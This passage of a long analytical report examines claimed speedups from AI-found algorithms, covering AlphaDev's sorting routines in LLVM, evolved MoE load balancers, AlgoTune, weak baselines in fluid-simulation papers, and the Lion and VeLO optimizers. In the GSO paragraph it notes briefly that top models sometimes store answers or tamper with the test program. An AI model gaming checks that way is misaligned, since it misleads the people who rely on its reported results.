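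That leaves the swap move, but a shorter program isn't always faster. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) presented a three-element sort in ordinary C++ that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, yet ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast in his benchmarks. He thinks someone had very likely written it before. The speedup depended heavily on the compiler. On one AMD processor, the ratio was 1.07 with one compiler and 1.25 with another. Neri also ran AlphaDev's version as fixed assembly code, which a compiler can't rearrange, while LLVM uses a C++ translation. His result casts doubt on whether the 17-instruction program is the fastest way to sort three numbers, but it does not show that the library's routine is slow.

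Neri also disputes Mankowitz and colleagues' claim that a brute-force search of about 10³² programs proved that no three-element sort has fewer than 17 instructions. He gives one with 14, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which has no branches but looks up each number's destination in a small table. Both are outside AlphaDev's search space, where a program could read and write each memory location only once. The original statement didn't limit the claim to this narrower set of instructions, but within it the claim seems to hold, as Ullrich and Hack also arrive at 11 instructions plus the six loads and stores.

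Ullrich and Hack come closest to showing that conventional search could have found such routines. Their program starts with all possible orderings of the input and extends partial programs one instruction at a time, recording each partial program's effect on every ordering. It discards a partial program that has overwritten one of the numbers or can't finish within the remaining instructions. If two partial programs have the same effect, it keeps one. On an ordinary notebook computer, the search found routines for three to five elements about 100 times faster than AlphaDev, which used up to 16 cores of Google's TPU chips for training and up to 512 processes to play the game. The search also lists all the shortest solutions for three elements, so one can time each of them and keep the fastest. AlphaDev returns a single program and cannot determine whether a shorter one exists.

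But Ullrich and Hack published after AlphaDev, on a problem that DeepMind had already defined and shown to be solvable. They tried several established methods, including constraint solvers and random search, and none worked for more than three elements. Their own method becomes impractical at about six elements because the number of orderings to check grows quickly. A variant of AlphaDev saved three instructions for six elements, two for seven and one for eight.

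For DeepMind's own comparison, Mankowitz and colleagues adapted an existing stochastic search, which makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements, and gave it at least as much computing time as AlphaDev. Starting from an empty program, the search never found a correct sorting routine. On the variable-length problems, it did worse than AlphaDev even when it began with a good solution and examined up to 31 trillion programs, against at most 12 million for AlphaDev. One handicap was that it could only minimize program length, because timing every candidate would have taken too long. AlphaDev's neural network predicts running times, so the team had to measure fewer than 0.002% of its programs.

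For the fixed-length routines, however, the stochastic search matched AlphaDev on three, four and five elements and needed less computing time when the researchers started it from a near-optimal program. An engineer improving libc++ would have started this way, since the networks were in the literature. Simple searches also do well in later cases when people supply a good starting point. AlphaDev's advantage in this experiment was in starting from nothing and in programs with branches, and the code that LLVM accepted required neither.

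The best argument for AlphaDev is that nobody had previously brought these techniques into libc++. Seven years after Codish and his co-authors published their networks, the library's sorting routines still used branches, and Mankowitz and colleagues describe their patch as the first change to these routines in over a decade. Getting it accepted required measuring the code on three processor families and defending it through ten weeks of review. The reviewers also improved the patch. One suggested extending it from integers to floating-point numbers, and Dionne suggested restricting it to simple comparisons. Users of the library got faster sorting as a result, but the credit for most of that gain belongs to known techniques and the people who brought them into the library.

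### The code from 2022 to 2026

LLVM accepted the patch in April 2022, fourteen months before DeepMind announced it. At first the new routines existed alongside the old ones under separate names. In October 2024 Nikolas Klauser, who had also reviewed the original patch, merged the two sets, so that the compiler selects the branch-free version when the data type and comparison allow it. The sequence of comparisons and swaps stayed the same.

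In *Reapply "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*, Klauser (2024) explains that the project had reverted an earlier attempt at that cleanup because it seemed to slow down small sorts. He restored it because it also fixed a slowdown in larger ones. Changes in the surrounding code can thus cancel a small gain, or bring it back, even if no one edits the routines themselves.

In the May 2026 version of LLVM's source code, the swap move occurs once in the three-element routine, saving one instruction out of 18, and three times in the five-element routine, saving three out of 46. These savings are the same as in 2022. The library also uses the three-element routine to choose pivots, calling it four times for each stretch of more than 128 elements, so the swap move runs throughout a large sort of numbers. Whether the processor executes one fewer copy depends on the compiler, which translates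 the C++ anew for each program. During the 2022 review, nobody knew how to force the compiler to use conditional moves.

Four years in a heavily used library is good evidence that the code is correct and harmless. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gain, because maintainers have no reason to remove a few working lines, even if those lines save little time.

### A larger gain that LLVM withdrew

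In March 2022, while Gelmi's patch was under review, *Modify std::sort* (nilayvaish, 2022) proposed changing the partitioning step to use a published method called BlockQuickSort. Instead of branching after each comparison with the pivot, the program records the results for 64 elements as the ones and zeros of a 64-bit number, then uses them to find and swap the elements on the wrong side. Like the small routines, this method avoids branches that the processor has to predict, but it applies to the part of sorting that takes most of the time.

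| 262,144 32-bit integers | Before, nanoseconds per element | After | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 62.6 | 30.1 | −52% |
| Already ascending | 0.93 | 1.35 | +45% |
| Descending | 1.89 | 2.38 | +25% |
| Ascending, then descending | 4.90 | 7.39 | +51% |
| All equal | 0.63 | 1.23 | +95% |

The time to sort random numbers fell by half, a percentage gain about thirty times what DeepMind reported for arrays of this size. Ordered data took longer to sort, but the losses are small in absolute terms because sorting an ordered array takes so little time. Sorting a random array took 32.5 nanoseconds less per element and sorting an ascending one took 0.42 nanoseconds more, so the losses on about 77 ascending arrays would cancel the gain on one random array of the same length.

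LLVM nevertheless removed this change from release 16 in April 2023. Dionne (2023) gives safety as the reason in *Revert the bitset sort optimization*. C++ lets programmers supply their own comparison function, which must not treat an element as smaller than itself. A common mistake is to break this rule by writing "less than or equal" instead of "less than". Part of the new code scanned forward until it found an element that was not smaller than the pivot, without checking for the end of the array, so a faulty comparison could make it read unrelated memory past the end. That is technically the user's error, but Dionne knew that such functions existed in real programs and wanted time to prepare a proper answer for release 17.

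When Dionne removed the faster partitioning from release 16, he left AlphaDev's routines in. They did not carry the same risk of reading past the end of the range, because a sorting network reads and writes only the three, four or five elements it receives, whatever the comparison function returns. The faster partitioning was back by October 2024, when Klauser reorganized the code that contained it. In the 2026 source, its scans have checks that catch such reads if the user has enabled them.

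## Speedups over slow reference code: load balancing and numerical routines

The sorting code that LLVM replaced was slow, but people were running it, so the replacement saved them time. Other speedups are measured against reference code, which shows how a method works and may never have been meant to be fast. A load-balancing program from the University of California, Berkeley, is 5 or 146 times as fast as existing code, depending on which program it is compared with.

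### Spreading experts over GPUs

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. A layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. Companies that serve these models spread the experts over many GPUs. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, explain that training keeps the experts about equally busy, but real requests can use some more than others. The GPUs wait for each other at every layer, so the busiest one determines how long the layer takes.

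A load balancer uses recent traffic to find a better layout. It distributes groups of experts across machines, makes extra copies of the busiest experts and assigns the copies to GPUs. The balance factor measures how good the layout is. It is the average number of tokens per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU, so a perfect layout scores 1. The Berkeley speedup refers only to the balancer's own running time, not to the quality of the layout.

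In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from the open-source balancer of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It sorts the experts by load and assigns each in turn to the least busy GPU with a free slot. It uses a Python loop, which is slow because Python processes every step separately. OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, rewrote the balancer in up to 300 rounds. A 168-line simulator scored the results, giving equal weight to balance and running time. The search took about five hours and cost less than $10.

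The evolved program replaces the loops with tensor operations, which pass a whole array of numbers to compiled code at once. It also assigns the sorted experts to GPUs in a zigzag order instead of searching for the least busy GPU. Suppose eight experts with loads of 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 are assigned to four GPUs. The first four experts go to GPUs 1 to 4 in order, and the next four go in reverse, from GPU 4 to GPU 1, so every GPU has a total load of 90.

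The zigzag uses only the ranking of the loads, not their sizes, so it can produce a worse layout than DeepSeek's method. With loads of 10, 5, 4, 4, 1 and 1 on two GPUs with three slots each, DeepSeek's method gives totals of 12 and 13, and the zigzag gives 15 and 10. But on the team's test data, both programs had a balance factor of 0.66.

### One program, several speedups

Cheng and colleagues also had access to a non-public balancer from an unnamed AI company. It already used tensor operations and the same zigzag, and it is the baseline for the headline speedup of 5.0x. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) reported a second, faster program and raised the headline speedup to 13x.

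| Evolved program | Compared with | Old time | New time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | DeepSeek's code | 540 ms | 3.7 ms | 146x |
| October 2025 | the company's code | 19.6 ms | 3.7 ms | 5.3x |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek's code | 693 ms | 1.51 ms | 459x |
| December 2025 | the company's code | 19.5 ms | 1.51 ms | 12.9x |

The papers report these results carelessly. The October paper gives the speedup as 2x in its summary table and 5.0x in its text. The December paper credits the 13x speedup to OpenEvolve in the introduction and to another framework, ShinkaEvolve, in the case study, and still describes it as a fivefold improvement in one summary line. Its table of average scores over three runs is also less impressive than the 13x figure. The human-written code scores 0.127. Of six combinations of framework and language model, one scores higher, three score the same, and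 the two with ShinkaEvolve score lower. The 13x presumably comes from the best run.

melissapan, in *AI discovers a 5x faster MoE load balancing algorithm than human experts*, announced the October result on a programmers' forum. One of the developers put the gain over DeepSeek's code at 92x in the discussion, although the times in the paper imply 146x. Several commenters were unimpressed and said that any decent rewrite of a plain Python loop would do as well.

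They were largely right about the comparison with DeepSeek's code. The company's engineers had already cut the time from 540 to 19.6 milliseconds, which is 97% of the saving that the October program achieved. But the 5x speedup is measured against the engineers' code, not the Python loop, so this objection doesn't apply to it. However, outsiders can't run the engineers' code to check whether it was well written or did unnecessary work.

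It is also doubtful that the zigzag counts as a discovery. The pattern was already public, although Cheng and colleagues argue that the language models had probably never seen the company's code, which is not. A commenter pointed to a 2024 paper that reported a 4.2x speedup from a "snake pattern" in another load-balancing problem, and a member of the team agreed that the core idea was quite similar. The same team member made the more modest claim, which seems fair, that an experienced engineer would find this solution quickly, but a researcher who doesn't know it exists could now get it for a few dollars.

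### What the faster balancer saves

Commenters also asked whether the balancer's running time mattered. The developer who added DeepSeek's balancer to vLLM replied that the balancer took nearly half the time of each rearrangement. The rest was spent copying the experts' weights between GPUs.

If that half was 540 milliseconds, a whole rearrangement took about 1,080. The company's code would have cut this to about 560 milliseconds and the October program to 544, a further 3% saving. Going from 5x to 13x saves another 0.4%. Almost all of the practical gain therefore comes from removing the Python loop, which an engineer could have done without AI. The developer later sped up the copying too, and described the remaining overhead as almost negligible.

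The saving also depends on how often a server rearranges its experts. If it did so every ten minutes, for example, saving all 540 milliseconds would free 0.09% of its time. A faster balancer might make more frequent rearrangements worthwhile, which would keep the layout closer to current traffic. But the two case studies report only the balance factor and the balancer's running time, not how many tokens a server handles per second.

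A better balance factor would probably have helped more. At 0.66, the busiest GPU has about 1.5 times the average load, and perfect balance could cut the time for the experts' computations by up to a third. The evolved programs left the balance factor unchanged. The problem was still open in June 2026, when LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reported that load remained uneven after expert placement and introduced two methods to even it out as tokens are sent to the GPUs.

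DeepSeek's code was still a reasonable reference, because vLLM describes its own balancer as adapted from it. In *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, a blog post about the October result, Cheng, Wang and colleagues said they would put the evolved program into vLLM. The documentation of a later vLLM version still describes the default balancer as an adaptation of DeepSeek's.

In two other cases from the October paper, the size of the improvement depends on the reference. One is a program that reorders a table's rows and columns so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work. The evolved version ran about 3x as fast with similar results, partly because it avoided slow lookups in Pandas, a Python library for tables. The other is a policy for renting cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at short notice. The evolved policy saved 23.8% more than the simple policy the search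 started from, but only 7% more on average than the best published policy.

### AlgoTune: library routines as the reference

*AlgoTune* (Press, Amos and colleagues, 2025) compares programs written by language models with widely used reference code. The models had to speed up 120 programs from mathematics, physics and computer science. The references include methods from SciPy, scikit-learn and CVXPY, which are Python packages for scientific computing, machine learning and optimization. The models' programs were 1.58x as fast as the references on average. Press and colleagues found that the models made surface-level optimizations and did not discover any new algorithms.

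The benchmark has since grown to 154 tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, a model repeatedly edits and times its code within a fixed budget, and the benchmark checks the results on held-out inputs. The headline score is the harmonic mean of the speedups, so if half the tasks show no gain, the score cannot exceed 2x, however large the speedups on the other half.

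In January 2026, the best score on the AlgoTune leaderboard was 1.72x, by OpenAI's o4-mini. By March, it listed GPT-5.2 at 2.05x, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 2.02x, GPT-5.4 at 1.85x and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.47x. A score of 2.05x means that at least 51% of the tasks became faster. Models released since then may well do better. Surface optimizations also raise the score, so the score alone cannot show whether newer models have started to find new algorithms.

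Popular libraries are a fairer reference than a plain Python loop, but they can also be slower than a single task requires. SciPy has to work for many kinds of input, so its routines check their arguments and often use a safe method instead of the fastest one. A program written for one task can leave all that out. This saves time for someone who has only that task, but the SciPy developers couldn't use such a program as a replacement.

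GSO, another code optimization benchmark, is stricter. It counts an attempt as a success only if the model's code passes correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. It also checks for cheating, since top models sometimes store answers or tamper with the test program.

### How common weak baselines are

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) surveys research on neural networks that predict the behaviour of fluids, and measures how often researchers use weak baselines. Conventional programs make these predictions by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as velocity and pressure change over space and time. A neural network can be faster, but its answer is usually less accurate.

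McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of such a network with that of a conventional solver. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the network did better. They judged each of the 76 by two rules:

- The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time.
- The conventional method must be an efficient one for that equation.

Sixty articles, or 79%, broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful and 14 passed. The articles that passed tended to report smaller gains.

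The most cited article in the survey shows why the first rule matters. On a 256x256 grid, its network took 0.005 seconds and a conventional solver took 2.2 seconds. But the network was less accurate, and the solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy. Halving the resolution of a two-dimensional grid leaves a quarter of the points and usually allows time steps twice as long, which reduces the computation to about an eighth. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison with a more suitable solver at similar accuracy, the claimed speedup of up to 1000x fell to 7x, even though the network ran on a GPU and their solver ran on a laptop processor.

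They repeated ten comparisons in all, and in seven of them the stronger baseline beat the network. These five give an idea of the range:

| Problem | Claim for the network | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, most cited article | up to 1000x faster | 7x faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, another article | up to 80x faster | slightly slower |
| One-dimensional transport | 24x faster | 10x slower |
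| One-dimensional Burgers' equation | up to 1000x faster | 10x slower |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation | up to 12x faster | 35x to 500x slower |

The ten are not a random sample, since McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited articles on simple problems. The ratings also rest on two specialists' judgement, but McGreivy and Hakim asked every article's authors for corrections. They received 15 replies, six of which disagreed with them, and then changed six ratings.

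Besides weak baselines, selective reporting in abstracts adds to the optimism in this literature. Of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage, 61 mentioned the comparison of speed or computing resources in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim also sampled 60 articles about a type of network that specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers, and only five of those abstracts mentioned that it was slower.

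The 79% doesn't generalize to all AI-discovered algorithms, because some of them are exact. A sorting routine, for example, can't be made faster by accepting a slightly worse answer. Only 25 of the 76 articles (33%) clearly broke the second rule, which also applies to exact algorithms. The other 35 failed only because of unequal accuracy. Even the 33% may not generalize, because it comes from a field where, according to McGreivy and Hakim, machine-learning researchers often lack expertise in the conventional methods. An engineer who replaces code in a running system usually knows that code better, but a research team that needs a large speedup for a paper may not look for a stronger baseline.

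McGreivy and Hakim also recommend reporting how often someone has to use the faster method before it repays its cost. If the search costs C, one run of the old program costs t and the speedup is s, the number of runs needed is

N = C/(t(1 − 1/s))

The number of runs needed to recover the cost of the search also depends on the reference code. If an hour costs the same on every machine involved, the five-hour search for the October load balancer pays for itself after about 34,000 runs for someone who was using DeepSeek's code, and after about 1.1 million runs for the company with the faster code.

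### Testing a reference

Readers can catch most of these problems by checking whether practitioners run the reference code, whether it is in a comparable language, so that a Python loop is not measured against compiled code, and whether both programs give equally accurate results.

| Comparison | In use? | Comparable language? | Equal accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancer against DeepSeek's code | yes, in adapted form | no | yes, on the test data |
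| Load balancer against the company's code | not public | yes | yes, on the test data |
| AlgoTune against library routines | yes | varies by task | yes, on held-back inputs |
| Most cited fluid article against its solver | yes, to generate its data | not the main problem | no |

A saving marked "no" under language is still real, because vLLM's users did wait for the Python loop. But the speedup mostly measures the value of a rewrite, and part of it should be credited to work that any competent programmer could do. Similar doubts arise when researchers compare a new training method with an untuned optimizer, or a GPU kernel with plain PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks. Unequal accuracy is a more serious problem, because the user may have been able to get the same speed from the old program by changing a setting.

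## Training optimizers found by search, retested against tuned baselines

Badly chosen settings, like slow reference code, can make a baseline slow. They are a common problem in research on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights during training. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) presented Lion, an optimizer found by a program search at Google, and reported that it reduced training computation by up to 5x. When other researchers trained language models with Lion and carefully tuned the older optimizer they compared it with, they found little or no reduction.

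A real gain would be valuable because the optimizer affects how long the whole training run takes. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, accounted for over 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model. At a 95% share, a 1.1x speedup of pretraining would save 8.6% of the total cost.

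### Two update rules

At each training step, the program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. For each weight w, it also computes a gradient g, the rate at which the loss would change if w increased. The optimizer uses the gradients to calculate how far to move each weight. The learning rate, η, scales all the moves.

AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight:

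m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g

v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

w ← w − η·(m/(√v + ε) + λ·w)

Here m is the average gradient, v is the average squared gradient and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The term λ·w, called weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero. (These formulas omit a correction that matters only in the first steps.)

Lion keeps only one average:

u = sign(β1·m + (1 − β1)·g)

m ← β2·m + (1 − β2)·g

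w ← w − η·(u + λ·w)

The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by exactly the learning rate, η. If a weight's gradient alternates between 3 and −1, its average is about 1 and its average square about 5, so AdamW moves the weight by only about 1/√5 = 0.45 times the learning rate. Lion therefore needs a lower learning rate than AdamW, a tenth as large in the examples Chen and colleagues give.

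### How the search worked

The search started from AdamW, written as a short program, and kept a pool of 1,000 programs. At each step, it drew two programs at random, changed one statement in the better one to make a new program, and discarded the oldest in the pool. It scored each candidate by training a small network for up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip. The most promising programs then had to beat the baseline on tasks 10 and 100 times as large. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days. Chen and colleagues simplified the winning program by hand, removing an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that made no difference.

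Lion's developers also tried two conventional searches with four times as much computing power. One tuned only AdamW's constants and the other generated programs at random, and both did clearly worse on the small tasks. But signSGD, a human-designed optimizer from 2018, already used only the sign of the gradient. Lion's main addition is to use different constants for the step (0.9) and the stored average (0.99). With a single constant for both, an image classifier reached 79.5 to 79.9% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for AdamW and 80.8% for Lion.

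### The headline savings and their settings

| Reported saving | What the networks did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| up to 5x less computation | classify images after pretraining on JFT, Google's internal image collection | a network with 305 million weights trained with Lion against one with 633 million trained with AdamW |
| 2.3x fewer steps | generate 256x256 images | the same network with Lion and AdamW |
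| up to 2x | predict text in books | the same network, 731 million weights |
| no difference in prediction error | predict text from a 1.6-trillion-token collection | 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, against Adafactor, a relative of AdamW |

The 5x figure comes from one test set, and on two others the saving was 3x. It is also based on networks of different sizes. But Chen and colleagues also report a same-size comparison, in which the smaller network did better after one million steps with Lion than it had in an earlier study after four million steps with AdamW.

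The last row matters most for large language models. The 2x saving came from a small academic dataset. Chen and colleagues left out the largest network on the other small academic dataset because it overfitted severely, learning the training text without getting better at new text. With far more data, Lion had no advantage in prediction error, although its models scored slightly higher on average on other language tests. Chen and colleagues list this result among Lion's limitations and note that the tasks where it only ties with AdamW have massive, high-quality datasets.

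The Lion paper tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Lion and AdamW, but it trained most of its ImageNet classifiers with 4,096 images per batch. In its own test of batch sizes, Lion did best with 4,096 and AdamW with 256. Large batches are useful in practice because they let many chips work at once, but this choice favours Lion. The image-generation test kept the learning rate constant throughout, which can also distort a comparison.

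### How settings create a speedup

One mistake is to choose a learning rate for one situation and reuse it in another. OpenAI's published recipe for GPT-3 gives a learning rate of 0.0006 for small models, and researchers used that recipe for the AdamW baseline when they tested several new optimizers. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to 2x as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A new optimizer with a well-chosen learning rate could therefore show a 2x speedup over the published recipe without being any better than tuned AdamW.

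Giving Lion and AdamW identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair. At Lion's typical learning rate, AdamW would move each weight only a tenth as far per step as it does at its own typical rate. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

Unequal tuning budgets have a similar effect. If a researcher tries thirty settings for a new optimizer and one for AdamW, the new one has thirty chances to do well. Wen and colleagues report that small deviations from the best settings were often enough to reverse the ranking of two optimizers. They also list ten optimizers with claimed speedups over AdamW, mostly 2x. The smallest claim, 1.4x for Soap, was the closest to their own measurements, and Soap was among the few that had originally been compared with a separately tuned baseline.

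Comparing two training methods before both have finished can also produce a false speedup. Training programs usually lower the learning rate gradually to near zero, and a model reaches its best loss only at the end of this decay. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key et al., 2023) describes two methods that train for the same number of steps and end with the same loss, but one takes less time per step. When the faster method finishes, the researcher compares it with the slower one, which is still partway through its schedule and has a high learning rate. With a shorter schedule, the slower method might have reached the same loss by then. Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake in the papers behind four of the six training methods they tested, though not in the Lion paper.

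### Steps to reach the same loss

Most optimizer papers measure speedup by comparing how many steps or tokens each method needs to reach the same loss. Wen and colleagues train AdamW for several lengths, fit a curve to the final losses, and use it to estimate how long AdamW would need to match the new optimizer. In an invented example, a new optimizer reaches a loss of 3.40 after 100,000 steps. Tuned AdamW's final loss is 3 + 4.2/√T and untuned AdamW's is 3 + 5.6/√T, where T is the length of the run in thousands of steps. Each point on these curves is the final loss of a complete run with its own learning-rate decay.

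Tuned AdamW reaches 3.40 when 4.2/√T = 0.40, which gives √T = 10.5 and T = 110.25. Untuned AdamW reaches it when √T = 14, so T = 196.

| Run | Loss after 100,000 steps | Steps to reach 3.40 | Speedup of the new optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New optimizer | 3.40 | 100,000 | |
| AdamW, tuned | 3.42 | 110,250 | 1.10x |
| AdamW, untuned | 3.56 | 196,000 | 1.96x |

Most of the apparent twofold speedup in this example comes from the baseline's settings. The measured speedup is also sensitive to small changes in loss, because the loss curve is nearly flat by the end of training and a small change corresponds to many steps. Random variation of 0.01 in either direction in the new optimizer's loss would put its speedup over tuned AdamW anywhere from 1.05x to 1.16x.

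### Retests of Lion on language models

Kaddour and colleagues compared Lion with AdamW on two older types of language model, BERT and T5, using a single GPU. They gave each method 6, 12 or 24 hours, adjusted the decay to fit that time and tuned every method's settings. After pretraining, they scored the models on standard language tests, where higher is better:

| Model and test | Training time | AdamW | Lion |
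|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GLUE | 6 hours | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| BERT, GLUE | 24 hours | 77.9 | 71.4 |
| BERT, SuperGLUE | 24 hours | 57.9 | 57.2 |
| T5, instruction following | 6 hours | 34.2 | 20.8 |
| T5, instruction following | 24 hours | 39.5 | 33.7 |

They describe the BERT results as about the same, which is true of SuperGLUE, but Lion scored 6.5 points lower on GLUE. Gaps this large may also mean that Lion wasn't working properly in their setup. Its GLUE scores after 6 hours varied enormously between repeated runs, and on T5 it needed an extra adjustment to train well. A retest can also be unfair to the new method, so these numbers are stronger evidence that Lion is not an easy replacement for AdamW than that it is much worse.

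The two larger studies from 2025 are more informative. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, a common rule of about 20 tokens per weight. On the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time, repeating until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. Lion performed similarly to AdamW, at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly better, but it fell further behind as models grew.

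For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 GPU-hours and found that Lion's results depended heavily on the setup. On a model with 124 million weights, Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but was at least as good as AdamW with batches of 262,000. It also beat AdamW at an intermediate batch size when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start of training. But on a model with 720 million weights, Lion scaled poorly even with batches of a million tokens.

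Both studies thus contradict the trend in the Lion paper, where the speedup on books grew from 1.5x to 2x as the model got larger. Wen and colleagues rank Muon and Soap as the best optimizers, while Semenov and colleagues prefer AdEMAMix and MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size, but also to learning rates that Semenov and colleagues carried over from smaller models. If they are right, even 2,900 training runs were not enough to tune every method fully.

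### Gains that shrink as models grow

Other optimizers' results also get worse with size, as Lion's do. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the best optimizers, all designed by people, were up to 1.4x as fast as AdamW on the smallest model, about 1.3x as fast on models with 300 and 520 million weights, and about 1.1x as fast at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, their lower loss no longer improved results on other tests, where models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% and those trained with Muon averaged 66.98%.

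These speedups are measured in tokens, not time. The best optimizers multiply whole matrices at each step, which Wen and colleagues say can add less than 10% to the time per step in a good implementation. An overhead close to 10% would cancel most of a 1.1x speedup.

Neither study included a model with more than 1.2 billion weights, so their results don't show what happens at the size of the leading language models. But a result from a model with 100 million weights is weak evidence of a saving at a much larger size. Research teams still use small models because they take less compute to train, and searches like Google's have to use even smaller ones because they test thousands of candidates.

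### VeLO: an optimizer that is itself a neural network

VeLO, another optimizer from Google, goes further than Lion. Instead of a short formula, it uses a neural network that reads information about the gradients and the progress of training and outputs the change to each weight. Training that network on thousands of small machine-learning tasks took about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly forty times as many TPU-days as the search for Lion. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, summarize its developers' claims. VeLO needed no tuning and was at least 4x as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on half of the tasks in its developers' own test suite. (Adam is AdamW without the separate weight decay.)

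Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks: classifying images, reconstructing medical scans, and predicting ad clicks and molecular properties. They ran the competing optimizers with default settings, so any bias from poor tuning should have favoured VeLO. Adam reached the target for training performance on all four tasks. VeLO reached it within the time limit on only one, where it took 13,215 seconds and Adam took 9,277.

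VeLO did better on validation data, which the network had not seen during training. It reached three of four targets, while Adam reached one. Users care more about performance on such data, so this result favours VeLO. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less closely, which people can also achieve by stopping a conventional optimizer early. In their image-classification results, a run with optimized settings reached 77.5% validation accuracy, compared with 72.9% for VeLO.

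VeLO also turned out to need tuning. Users must specify the number of training steps in advance. When Rezk and colleagues entered 75% of the actual number, VeLO reached the training target on the ad-click task, which it had missed before, but missed the target on the molecule task.

VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months to train, so it needs a large speedup to recover that compute. If it always achieved 4x, it would save 75% of the compute for each job, and users would have to apply it to jobs that would otherwise take a total of 5,333 TPU-months before it saved as much as its training used. At 1.1x, that total would be 44,000 TPU-months.

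### What remains in Lion's favour

Lion's clearest advantage is memory. AdamW stores two extra numbers for each weight and Lion stores one. For a model with 7.5 billion weights, that saves 30 gigabytes at four bytes per number, or 15 gigabytes at two. This saving follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone tuned the baseline. Chen and colleagues needed at least 16 TPU chips to train one image classifier with AdamW but only 8 with Lion. They also measured 2 to 15% more steps per second, and Semenov and colleagues confirm that optimizers of this type are slightly faster per step.

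However, people have designed other memory-saving optimizers. One of them, Adam-mini, also performed almost as well as AdamW in the tests by Wen and colleagues. Its disadvantage shrank as models grew, while Lion's increased.

All three retests of Lion used language models, so they don't refute its results on images. Lion may still be a good choice for image models, especially with large batches. A later search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), gives the method some further support. It produced an optimizer that also uses the signs of gradients, which the paper presents as independent evidence that the technique works. But the search trained its candidates for only 500 steps. Semenov and colleagues report that warmup, when the learning rate rises to its peak, usually takes around 2,000 steps for language models. They also found that many optimizers beat AdamW only in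 short runs.

### Lion and Muon in use

Chen and colleagues report that Google uses Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. This is evidence of practical value, but it comes from Lion's developers, who don't say how much Lion saves. For pretraining large language models, Wen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers had not widely adopted any of the new optimizers. The notable exception was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which was trained with a variant of Muon.

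Keller Jordan and other researchers published Muon in 2024, after developing it in a contest to train small language models quickly. While Lion gives every weight a step of the same size, Muon adjusts the update to each matrix of weights as a whole so that it is about equally strong in every direction. Wen and colleagues trace this approach to Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search space they used at Google lacked the functions needed to build a method like Shampoo, so their search could hardly have found one.

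Muon's adoption does not prove that it saves time at large scale. Wen and colleagues predict from smaller runs that it would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight, though Moonshot AI chose a variant of it for a far larger model. The prediction could easily be wrong, because it is for a model almost six times as large as any they trained. A reliable answer would require tuned runs of both optimizers at 7 billion weights.

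## The AI CUDA Engineer and errors in timing GPU code

The optimizer studies mostly measured correctly but compared the new method with a badly tuned competing method. With GPU kernels, the timings are often wrong, because the program that controls the test runs on the main processor while the kernel runs on a separate chip. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Within days, outsiders found that one was slower than PyTorch, and the company apologized.

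### The announcement and the revision

Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer starts from an operation written in PyTorch. Language models translate it into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and then speed it up by code evolution. An evaluator times each variant and compares its output with PyTorch's. The tasks came from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 neural-network workloads ranging from single operations (level 1) through short sequences of operations (level 2) to whole networks (level 3).

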